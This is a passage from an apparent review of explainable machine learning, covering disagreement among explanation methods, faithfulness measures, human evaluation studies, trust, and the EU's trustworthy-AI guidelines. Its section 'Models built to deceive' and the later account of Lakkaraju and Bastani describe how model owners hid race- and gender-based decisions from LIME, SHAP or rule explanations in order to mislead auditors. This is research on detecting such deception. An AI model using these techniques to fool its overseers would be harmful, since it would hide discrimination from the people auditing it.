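Developers often see more than one explanation of a prediction, though users rarely do. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

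Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. On a network trained with seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

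Some of this disagreement occurs because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure the effect of small changes, and they consistently agreed with each other. Integrated Gradients compares the case with a distant starting point, and agreed with a method that also multiplies by the input. Two conflicting rankings can therefore both be accurate, but that is little help to a user who sees one bar chart labelled "importance" and does not know what it measures.

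In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure faithfulness, so direct measurement cannot settle whether explanations are faithful. Two common measures remove features and check how the output changes. "Sufficiency" keeps only the features that the explanation names, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the explanation is faithful. "Comprehensiveness" removes those features, which should make the output fall sharply if the explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures can rank the same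 pair of explanations in opposite orders.

An invented model starts each applicant at a risk of 10%, adds 60 percentage points if the applicant has missed a payment or has high debts (or both), and adds 20 for a short credit history. It gives an applicant with all three problems a risk of 90%.

| Feature named in the explanation | Risk with only this feature | Risk without this feature |
|---|---|---|
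| Missed payment | 70% (falls by 20 points) | 90% (no fall) |
| Short credit history | 30% (falls by 60 points) | 70% (falls by 20 points) |

The two measures rank the features differently, though both are calculated correctly. The missed payment scores higher on sufficiency because it produces most of the risk by itself, but the short credit history scores higher on comprehensiveness because the high debts fully replace the missed payment's effect when it is removed.

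Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation. They examined a US bank's proposed method for choosing which reasons to give rejected applicants. The legal setting justified some of the method's built-in choices but left others open. Developers who report that an explanation is "faithful" should therefore name the measure they used.

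### Models built to deceive

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner could also cause these failures on purpose. They used real data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants to build models whose predictions depended only on race or gender. LIME and SHAP usually ranked a harmless feature as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

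The deception works because both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The model can treat those cases differently from real applicants, so an explanation may describe behaviour that never affects a real applicant. Comparing the decisions for real people of different races would have revealed the discrimination, which an auditor relying on the explanations would have missed.

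Slack and colleagues designed their models to exploit this gap, so their success rates do not measure how often ordinary explanations mislead. But honest developers have the same underlying problem, because they did not train their models on the artificial cases either.

### What the mathematics rules out

Some limits of feature attribution are mathematical, so better software cannot remove them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. For moderately flexible models such as neural networks, they proved that a user with only these attributions may do no better than random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise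 the output.

To see why, suppose a network's risk estimate depended only on income, with an average of 12% and an estimate of 31% for one applicant. SHAP must attribute the whole 19-point difference to income. It does so whether a little more income would raise or lower the estimate, because the attribution is based on the applicant's difference from the average, not on the slope at the applicant's income.

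The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time and compared the true effects with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For example, a loan officer who wants to know whether lower debts would help an applicant would learn more by entering lower debts into the system than by reading a bar chart of attributions.

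*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to other types of explanation. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For example, someone told that £45,000 would have been enough can't infer that £46,000 would be too if the model's decisions could flip back and forth as the amount rises.

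The explanations become informative with further guarantees, for instance that the decision tree is shallow, that the output cannot change abruptly, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. Günther and colleagues say that without such guarantees one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations. This goes too far for a user with a narrow question, since the statement about £45,000 is still true and may be all the applicant wanted to know. But the warning is fair for anyone trying to infer a model's general behaviour from individual explanations.

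Correlated features can also make faithful rankings unstable. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, and training involves random choices, so one run may produce a model that relies more on income and the next a model that relies more on the ratio, with equal accuracy. A ranking can then stay the same between runs only by contradicting one of the models or declaring a tie. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and free of ties at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

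The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their attributions. This reduced reversals to below 1%, and the method reports ties between interchangeable features. The average is a better guide to which features matter in the data, but it may not describe the single model that refused the applicant. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead assigns credit to groups of features, which avoids having to split it between features that belong together.

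### Attempts at guarantees

Some recent work tries to provide guarantees for explanations. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes testing explanations separately from predictions and certifying the conditions under which an explanation's faithfulness stays above one limit and its instability below another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides provable stability for explanations that identify which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour. It also warns that people may mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

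Stability is useful, but it doesn't make an explanation faithful. A program that gave income 50 points and debts 30 for every applicant, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure can give its top score to a completely unfaithful method. Certificates of faithfulness depend on the measure used, and the available measures conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists certified attributions among the field's open problems.

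A more promising idea is to train the model to handle the kinds of altered inputs that will later be used to explain it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone alters the input, and if training prepared the model for such alterations. This deals with the artificial cases that cause problems for LIME and SHAP, but developers must plan for explanation before training, so it doesn't help with a black-box model that a hospital or bank has already bought.

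### Persuasion without information

Users usually cannot tell when an explanation is unfaithful. They see a bar chart or a highlighted X-ray and judge it by whether it makes sense to them. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation wrongly shows that it does, the clinician relies on the diagnosis because of evidence the model did not use.

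In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cites research in which explanations with no useful information still made people over-confident in their decisions. So if users follow advice more often after seeing an explanation, that does not show they learned anything about the model. Researchers can check by giving some users a dummy explanation, such as a saliency map from a network with random weights. If those users follow the advice just as often and are no worse at spotting its errors, the real explanation gave the other users no useful information about when to rely on the model.

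## When is interpretability needed, and how can it be tested?

Testing explanations on people takes time and money, so it helps to know which systems need them. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked when explanations are needed and how to test them. They considered these questions urgent partly because they expected EU law to require explanations from 2018. They wrote that researchers at the time mostly relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that people must be able to understand it. Others declared a whole class of models, such as short lists of rules, interpretable and looked for the most accurate model in that class. A developer couldn't use either approach to find out whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one with few stored examples, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same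 kind of explanation.

### Incomplete problems

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A developer has to turn what people want into something a program can optimise, such as the share of correct predictions. This leaves out some of what they want, often because nobody knows how to write it down. An explanation can help people notice how the omission has affected the model.

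Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record and warns a doctor when the risk passes 20%. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. If the model's training data included few similar patients, it might give a risk of 25% with a plausible range from 15% to 35%. The doctor can allow for this uncertainty because a statistician can calculate the range.

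Now suppose the developers trained the model to predict which patients doctors had diagnosed with sepsis. Some past patients had sepsis that nobody diagnosed, so the model learned to predict the diagnosis rather than the disease. Nobody knows how large the resulting error is, and more records from the same hospital would not reduce it. The problem is incomplete because the hospital wants to predict who has sepsis, and the training data only show who was diagnosed with it.

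Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which this happens:

- **Scientific understanding.** A researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can state in full what counts as knowledge. The researcher asks for explanations and tries to turn them into knowledge.
- **Safety.** Developers cannot list, let alone test, every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- **Ethics.** A lender may want a "fair" model without being able to define fairness precisely enough for a program. Even a lender who protects certain groups may overlook a bias that nobody expected.
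- **Mismatched objectives.** The program optimises a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a system for choosing treatments might aim at lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drugs.
- **Trade-offs.** Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict. Even when developers can define both, they may not know exactly how much of one they lose by gaining more of the other.

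The asthma rule is a case of mismatched objectives, since the pneumonia project used deaths among hospital patients as a stand-in for the risk of treating someone at home. Explanations probably help least with trade-offs, because a hospital that fully understands its model still has to decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy.

### When people can do without explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are programs that place advertisements, sort post by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding.

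The words "in real use" matter here, since good results on held-back records did not make the pneumonia models safe for asthmatics.

In *When do we need interpretability?*, the statistician Peng (2017) doubted that the division between systems that need explanations and systems that don't would last. A study of air pollution and lung cancer seems to need an explanation, while a film recommendation doesn't seem to, because all that matters is whether the viewer likes the film. But Peng argued that a lack of interpretability is fine only until something goes wrong and people have to work out which part to fix. Peng also expected the demand for interpretability to spread as it has for reproducibility, which scientists once demanded only of certain kinds of study and now increasingly expect of all of them.

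This is a good argument for building systems that developers can diagnose, but a weaker one for showing every user an explanation with every prediction. A film service can investigate a fault after it appears, while a hospital has more reason to want doctors to catch the fault before it affects a patient.

In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) later gave interpretability a more modest role, as one of several ways to check whether a system behaves as promised. Developers can also publish their data and code, measure performance before and after release, or build in a guarantee, such as that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Measurement can catch many small disparities in loan decisions that a person reading explanations would miss. However, someone has to decide in advance what to measure, whereas an explanation can reveal a fault that nobody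 was looking for.

The hospital could therefore count its alert's missed cases and false alarms without explaining how the model produces alerts. An explanation becomes useful if, for example, the model relies heavily on whether a doctor has already ordered a blood test for infection. The alert would then mostly repeat what the doctor suspected, though a count of correct alerts could look excellent.

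### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels, according to whether people take part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and the real task. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could show doctors a risk score alone for half the alerts, chosen at random, and a score with an explanation for the rest. Researchers would then compare how many patients with sepsis got prompt treatment and how many other patients got antibiotics they did not need. In a shorter version, doctors might review perhaps thirty old cases in an afternoon. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. For example, some doctors might get a colleague's note about why the patient looks septic, which would show how much a good explanation can help.

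Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simplified task. The people need not be experts, so researchers can recruit many of them cheaply. Suppose the explanation consists of two rules: the system raises an alert if the patient's temperature is above 38.5 °C and their heart rate is above 110, or if their systolic blood pressure is below 90. Researchers could use these rules in three kinds of test:

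- In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, people see the explanation and a new case and predict the model's output. A patient with a temperature of 39 °C, a heart rate of 100 and a blood pressure of 120 should not set off the alert.
- In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. For this patient, a heart rate of 115 would be enough.

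The correct answer in a simulation test is the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the patient. Someone could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing whether the rules are medically sound.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead measure a property that serves as a proxy for interpretability. A common proxy is sparsity, which means using few elements, so a version of the alert with two rules scores better than one with twelve. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most suitable when experiments with people have already shown that the kind of model is understandable. These tests may also be appropriate when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical, as it might be if doctors had to treat septic patients using an untested explanation.

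Doshi-Velez and Kim's main principle is that the evaluation should match the claim. Timing the program and counting the rules can support a claim to have found a faster way to produce short rule lists. But a researcher who claims that the rules help doctors treat sepsis needs to test the rules with doctors, or at least with people doing a very similar task.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Few developers can run an application-grounded test of every explanation they consider. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix that would let them learn from each other's tests, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well the method worked for the task, for instance how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

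A program could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern in the cells, much as film services predict ratings from what similar viewers liked. With two factors, each task gets two numbers, t₁ and t₂, and each method gets m₁ and m₂, chosen so that

performance ≈ t₁m₁ + t₂m₂.

Suppose the first factor reflects the need for quick reading and the second reflects the need for full detail. In the invented numbers below, the sepsis alert mostly needs to be read quickly, while a study of a large genetic dataset mostly needs full detail.

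| Task | Short rule list (0.8, 0.2) | Full report on every feature (0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Genetic study (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Even if nobody had tried the full report on the sepsis alert, the program could predict a poor result of 0.27, provided it had learned the task's numbers from other methods' results on that task and the report's numbers from its results on other tasks. People would still have to work out what each factor means and test their guess with new experiments.

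Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the kind of explanation a task needs may depend on whether users need to understand one decision or the model's general behaviour, how much time they have, and how much they know. It may also depend on what is incomplete about the problem and how badly. A doctor at the bedside and a moderator checking a social media post might need similar explanations, since both have to judge one case quickly.

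The suggested factors for methods mostly concern "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, such as a single blood test, a concept that combines several features, such as "signs of kidney failure", or a typical past case, which holds far more information than one feature. Methods differ in the kind and number of chunks they use, whether they build new chunks from simpler ones, how the chunks combine, and how they present uncertainty. Expertise affects which chunks a user finds natural, so a specialist may prefer a larger explanation that includes familiar facts.

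These were hypotheses, and filling the matrix would be expensive because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for public collections of test cases, with experts available to judge them. In the clinical cases, the system would have the patient's record but not what only a clinician at the bedside can observe.

Later work has developed the factors more than the cells. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes first establishing what explanation a task requires, then designing the algorithm to provide it. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, examined which evaluation criteria matter most for different uses of explanations, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. Knowing what each kind of user needs helps describe the rows of the matrix, but it does not show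 which methods work.

### How often researchers test with people

Most research on explainability seems to stop at the functional level. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested their method with people, while 109 had not.

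The 0.7% figure is probably too low, because the search missed any paper that tested with users but didn't use one of the chosen terms in its title or abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five had tested with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too small, only 7% of papers would have such tests.

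Some of the other papers did not break Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule. A paper about computing Shapley values faster, for example, makes no claim about users, so it needs no user test. The more worrying papers claim, without checking, that people will understand a method because it uses plain language or short explanations. Many of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Some researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

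If researchers rarely test with users, it matters a lot whether the cheaper tests predict what users will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open problem in 2017, and there is now some evidence on it.

### Do proxies predict what people understand?

Doshi-Velez and Kim both contributed to the most careful attempt to connect measurable properties with human performance, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. The rules described the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use outside knowledge. The researchers ran six experiments with 150 online recruits each. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on one question, which left about 370 of the 900.

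Participants used the rules for three tasks. They chose a meal or medicine that the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the answer. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared.

New concepts slowed people down most, adding around 20 seconds between the simplest and most complex versions. Greater length added around 10 seconds, an effect that was statistically significant in at least one of the two settings. Repeated conditions added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not significant in either setting. Some researchers had been designing rule lists to avoid repetition, but Lage and colleagues suggest that they should worry more about length and new concepts.

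Participants also took about 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when a separate line defined the conditions as a concept and the rule referred to it by name than when a longer rule spelled the conditions out. This might be a reason to write "blood pressure below 90" in the sepsis alert instead of inventing a label such as "state B". But doctors already know what "septic shock" means, while every concept in the alien rules was new to participants. Lage and colleagues left open whether familiar concepts would also slow people down.

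None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took longer over hard rules rather than making more mistakes. A doctor with only ten seconds could not take that extra time. The experiments therefore support using length and new concepts as proxies for how quickly people can apply a set of rules, at least among people who have shown they can follow such rules.

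The evidence is much weaker for counterfactual explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants rated whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction seemed accurate. The researchers compared these ratings with seven automated measures, including sparsity (here, the number of features changed) and proximity (the distance between the real case and the altered one).

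Across all 85 explanations, only one measure correlated significantly with the overall rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). This measure compares the altered case's closeness to real cases with the new prediction and its closeness to cases with other predictions. The remaining measures, including sparsity and proximity, had correlations below 0.1. Preferences also varied by subject. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in explanations about mushrooms, but more informative explanations about obesity. They found no significant relationship for heart disease.

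Combining the measures hardly helped. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model. The best combination accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings, and since it was the best of so many, some of that was probably due to chance.

Each subject had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to detect strong relationships but not moderate ones. The study also measured only people's opinions of the explanations and did not test whether they could use them. A short counterfactual might help someone predict the model's behaviour even if they found it unsatisfying. Still, the fact that an explanation changes few features is little evidence that people will like it.

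### Do simplified tasks predict real decisions?

A test with people can also mislead if the task is too different from the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation test with a decision task that used the same pictures and nearly the same explanations. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it recognised.

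In the simulation test, 183 people learned each meal's actual fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Most (58%) trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% would rather use that version.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. The 65 who saw the AI's recommendation with explanations had the opposite preference. Most trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (65%) and preferred that version (63%). But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time if it showed similar meals and only 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. When the AI was right, their accuracy was similar with both kinds of explanation.

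A developer who ran only the simulation test would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well and missed the difference in how often people resisted bad advice. People doing the real task preferred the version that left them more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, so relying on their preference would have led the developer to choose the wrong one.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can glance at it and accept the advice. The researchers also asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation test, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. A doctor who can simulate the sepsis alert perfectly in a quiet room may still ignore its rules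 on a busy ward.

The experiment is a limited model of professional work. The participants were online workers, and those without AI help answered only 46% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so they had little knowledge of their own to contribute, unlike doctors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they studied only one subject and two kinds of explanation. The results show that researchers cannot assume a simulation test will predict decisions, but they do not show how often such tests fail, or whether a better simplified task would predict decisions.

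### Realistic tests can disagree too

Even with real users, small design choices can change a test's result. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases from an online retailer that a model had found hard to classify. The analysts were less accurate when they saw the model's score than when they saw the purchase details alone, but explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

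In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a new version of an earlier test with the same three analysts. Half the purchases in the earlier test were fraudulent, while the new one kept the true rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also measured how much money wrong decisions would cost the retailer, counting a missed fraud as three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly blocked customer as 0.8 times the value.

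This time the model's score raised accuracy from 77% to 82% and cut the average time per decision from 79 to 51 seconds. The analysts blocked fewer honest customers but missed about as much fraud as before, so the money lost did not fall significantly. Adding explanations from LIME, a version of SHAP or a third method did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce losses, and it slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds per decision.

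Several things changed between the two studies, so nobody can tell which change reversed the result. The analysts also saw the conditions in sequence and may have got better at ignoring explanations as they went. But the comparison does show that a hospital testing its sepsis alert would have to keep sepsis as rare in the test as it is on the ward, let doctors order more tests before they decide, and count a missed case as worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

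Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested dummy explanations, which can help distinguish explanations that inform users from those that merely persuade them. Some named random features, and others named plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts noticed and rated this information much worse, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

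This is the most direct evidence here on whether functional measures predict real decisions. Any sensible measure of faithfulness should rank a SHAP explanation above a list of random features, but the analysts did not catch more fraud or lose less money with SHAP than with random features. The study had only three analysts and one task, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, a hospital should not expect doctors to make better decisions about sepsis just because an explanation scores well on a proxy.

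## What makes an AI system trustworthy?

People's opinions of a system can be quite different from how they use it. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts rated random explanations much worse than real ones but made about equally good decisions with both. Neither their ratings nor their decisions show whether the system was trustworthy.

Trust is a person's confidence in a system. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, which an observer can record regardless of what the person says about trust. A system is trustworthy if it and the people responsible for it have the properties that would justify trust in it.

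### Trust that fits the system

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A doctor with an instant and perfect test for sepsis would not need to trust an alert, because nothing would be uncertain. Lee and See thought people base their trust on how well a system performs, how it works and why its designers built it. Explanations mostly address how it works. A doctor might instead trust the alert because of its record on the ward, or distrust it because the hospital bought it to save money.

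Lee and See aim to match trust to what the system can do, rather than to increase it. Suppose 90% of sepsis alerts are correct on medical wards but only 50% on surgical wards, and both kinds of ward produce the same number of alerts. A doctor who is 70% confident in every alert has the right amount of trust on average, but trusts the alerts too little on medical wards and too much on surgical ones.

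Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. For example, a nurse may follow every alert because the hospital requires it. People may also trust a system highly just because its advice agrees with what they already think. A trust questionnaire would not show whether the advice was right or whether the person would have noticed if it was wrong.

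*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adds that people trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. The sepsis alert might be trustworthy for the contract "catch at least 90% of cases" but not for "work equally well for men and women". A claim that a system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it names the contract.

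They call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose two doctors trust the alert equally, one because it did well in a careful trial at the hospital and the other because its screen looks professional. If the developer had built a worse alert with the same screen, the trial would probably have gone badly and the first doctor would have lost confidence, while the second would have noticed no difference. Only the first doctor's trust is warranted, even though both are right that the alert is trustworthy.

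Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes to warranted trust. Someone can see how the system reaches its outputs and judge that reasoning sound, or can observe that its outputs are good, for instance in tests. The explanations developers show users mostly support the first route. The second may still warrant trust in a system that nobody can explain.

### Understanding is neither enough nor always necessary

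A system can be fully readable and still not deserve trust. If the lender with the five-line points table added two points for applicants from certain postal districts, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, the table would become unfair. This fault would be easy to find because anyone can read the new line. Other faults are harder to see. The point deducted for five years in the same job could disadvantage parents who left work to care for children. The lender would notice this only by comparing refusal rates for parents and other applicants.

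The table could also predict defaults poorly. If 12% of applicants with high scores default and 11% of those with low scores do, the scores are almost useless to the lender. The lender can't discover this by studying the points, because the evidence is in the repayment records.

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked. Psychiatrists have long used lithium to stabilise mood, and how it works is still uncertain. Doctors were right to use these drugs because there was good evidence that they helped.

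London also argues that medical theories are often wrong or incomplete, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than a good test. For example, cardiologists used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of them died more often than patients on a placebo.

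London concludes that insisting on explainable systems in medicine would be a mistake if they are less accurate, because patients would receive worse diagnoses. Researchers should instead show that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific task, and hospitals should use it only for that task.

A common objection to relying on testing is that it cannot cover every case, a point Doshi-Velez and Kim made about safety. This problem can be serious for rare conditions. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 30 patients with an unusual blood disorder and it gets all of them right. A system that was wrong about 5% of such patients would still get all 30 right about one time in five (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). Test results also go out of date more easily for a model than for a drug such as aspirin, because the model's inputs can change when a hospital buys new laboratory equipment or doctors start recording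 symptoms differently.

The asthma rule supports both sides. London's condition would have ruled out using the model to send patients home, because nobody had validated it for that task. But people can apply that condition only if they first notice that the tested task differs from the real one. In Pittsburgh, doctors noticed the danger by reading the rule, after tests had missed it.

London's argument is therefore a good reason not to require an explanation for every medical system, but a weaker reason to do without one where good trials are impossible or conditions change quickly. Even in those cases, an explanation helps only if it is faithful, and many post hoc explanations of black boxes offer no assurance that they are.

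### Trust that the system has not earned

Explanations can increase trust whether or not the system deserves it. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed a similar effect in requests between people. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Langer called such empty reasons placebic.

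In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) built a prototype app that recommended meals and divided 30 people into groups that saw no explanation, a real explanation or a placebic one, which gave no information about how the app had chosen. People who saw placebic explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones.

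With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a considerable difference between the two kinds of explanation. The stakes were also low, and Langer's experiment suggests that this matters. When the experimenter asked to copy 20 pages instead of five, the empty reason no longer increased agreement. Only 24% agreed, the same as with no reason, compared with 42% for the real reason. People may examine a reason more carefully when agreeing inconveniences them more. A doctor deciding about sepsis has more reason to examine an explanation carefully than someone choosing lunch, but usually has less time to do so.

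Explanations with real content can do more damage. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that used race and gender to recommend whether a court should release a defendant on bail, then generated explanations of it as short sets of if-then rules. Some explanations replaced race and gender with acceptable features correlated with them, such as a defendant's criminal record, so the rules still reproduced most of the model's decisions.

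Lakkaraju and Bastani showed the explanations to experts in the field and asked whether they would trust the model. The model was the same for everyone, but those who saw rules that omitted race and gender were far more willing to trust it than those who saw rules that mentioned them. An owner could mislead people this way without changing the model, by choosing a flattering explanation among several that fit its outputs well, whereas the deception by Slack and colleagues required a model specially designed to fool LIME and SHAP.

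In the same experiment, most of the experts who learned from an explanation that the model used race and gender rightly refused to trust it. A good explanation can lower trust, so a rise in trust is the wrong measure of its success. A better test is to show people explanations of good and bad models and see whether they trust the good ones more.

### The EU's definition

"Trustworthy AI" became an official goal in Europe through a group of outside advisers. In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethical guidelines. Many governments and institutions had already published lists of principles, but the Commission wanted something that people building AI could put into practice. The group's 52 members came from 28 countries and included academics, companies and civil society organisations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated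 the group, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The draft listed two components of trustworthy AI, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, along with five principles and ten requirements. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), came out on 8 April 2019 and listed three components, four principles and seven requirements.

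The three components are that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with all applicable laws. An ethical one also respects principles and values that the law may not cover. Robustness has a technical and a social side, and the group included it because AI can do harm even when its developers mean well. The pneumonia model is an example, because its developers wanted to spare patients unnecessary hospital stays.

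The group took its four principles from fundamental rights:

- Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with AI keep control over their own lives, and that systems do not manipulate or coerce them.
- Prevention of harm covers people's dignity as well as their physical and mental safety, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.
- Fairness means sharing benefits and costs justly and avoiding unfair bias, and also giving people a way to contest decisions.
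- Explicability means that processes are transparent, that people know what a system can do and what it is for, and that those affected can get an explanation of a decision as far as possible.

The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good. The final version asks for less on that point.

The seven requirements are meant to turn these principles into properties that somebody can work on:

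- **Human agency and oversight.** AI should help people make informed decisions, and people should oversee it. They can take part in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or keep the power to decide when to use it at all.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** A system should be accurate, secure and reliable, produce reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
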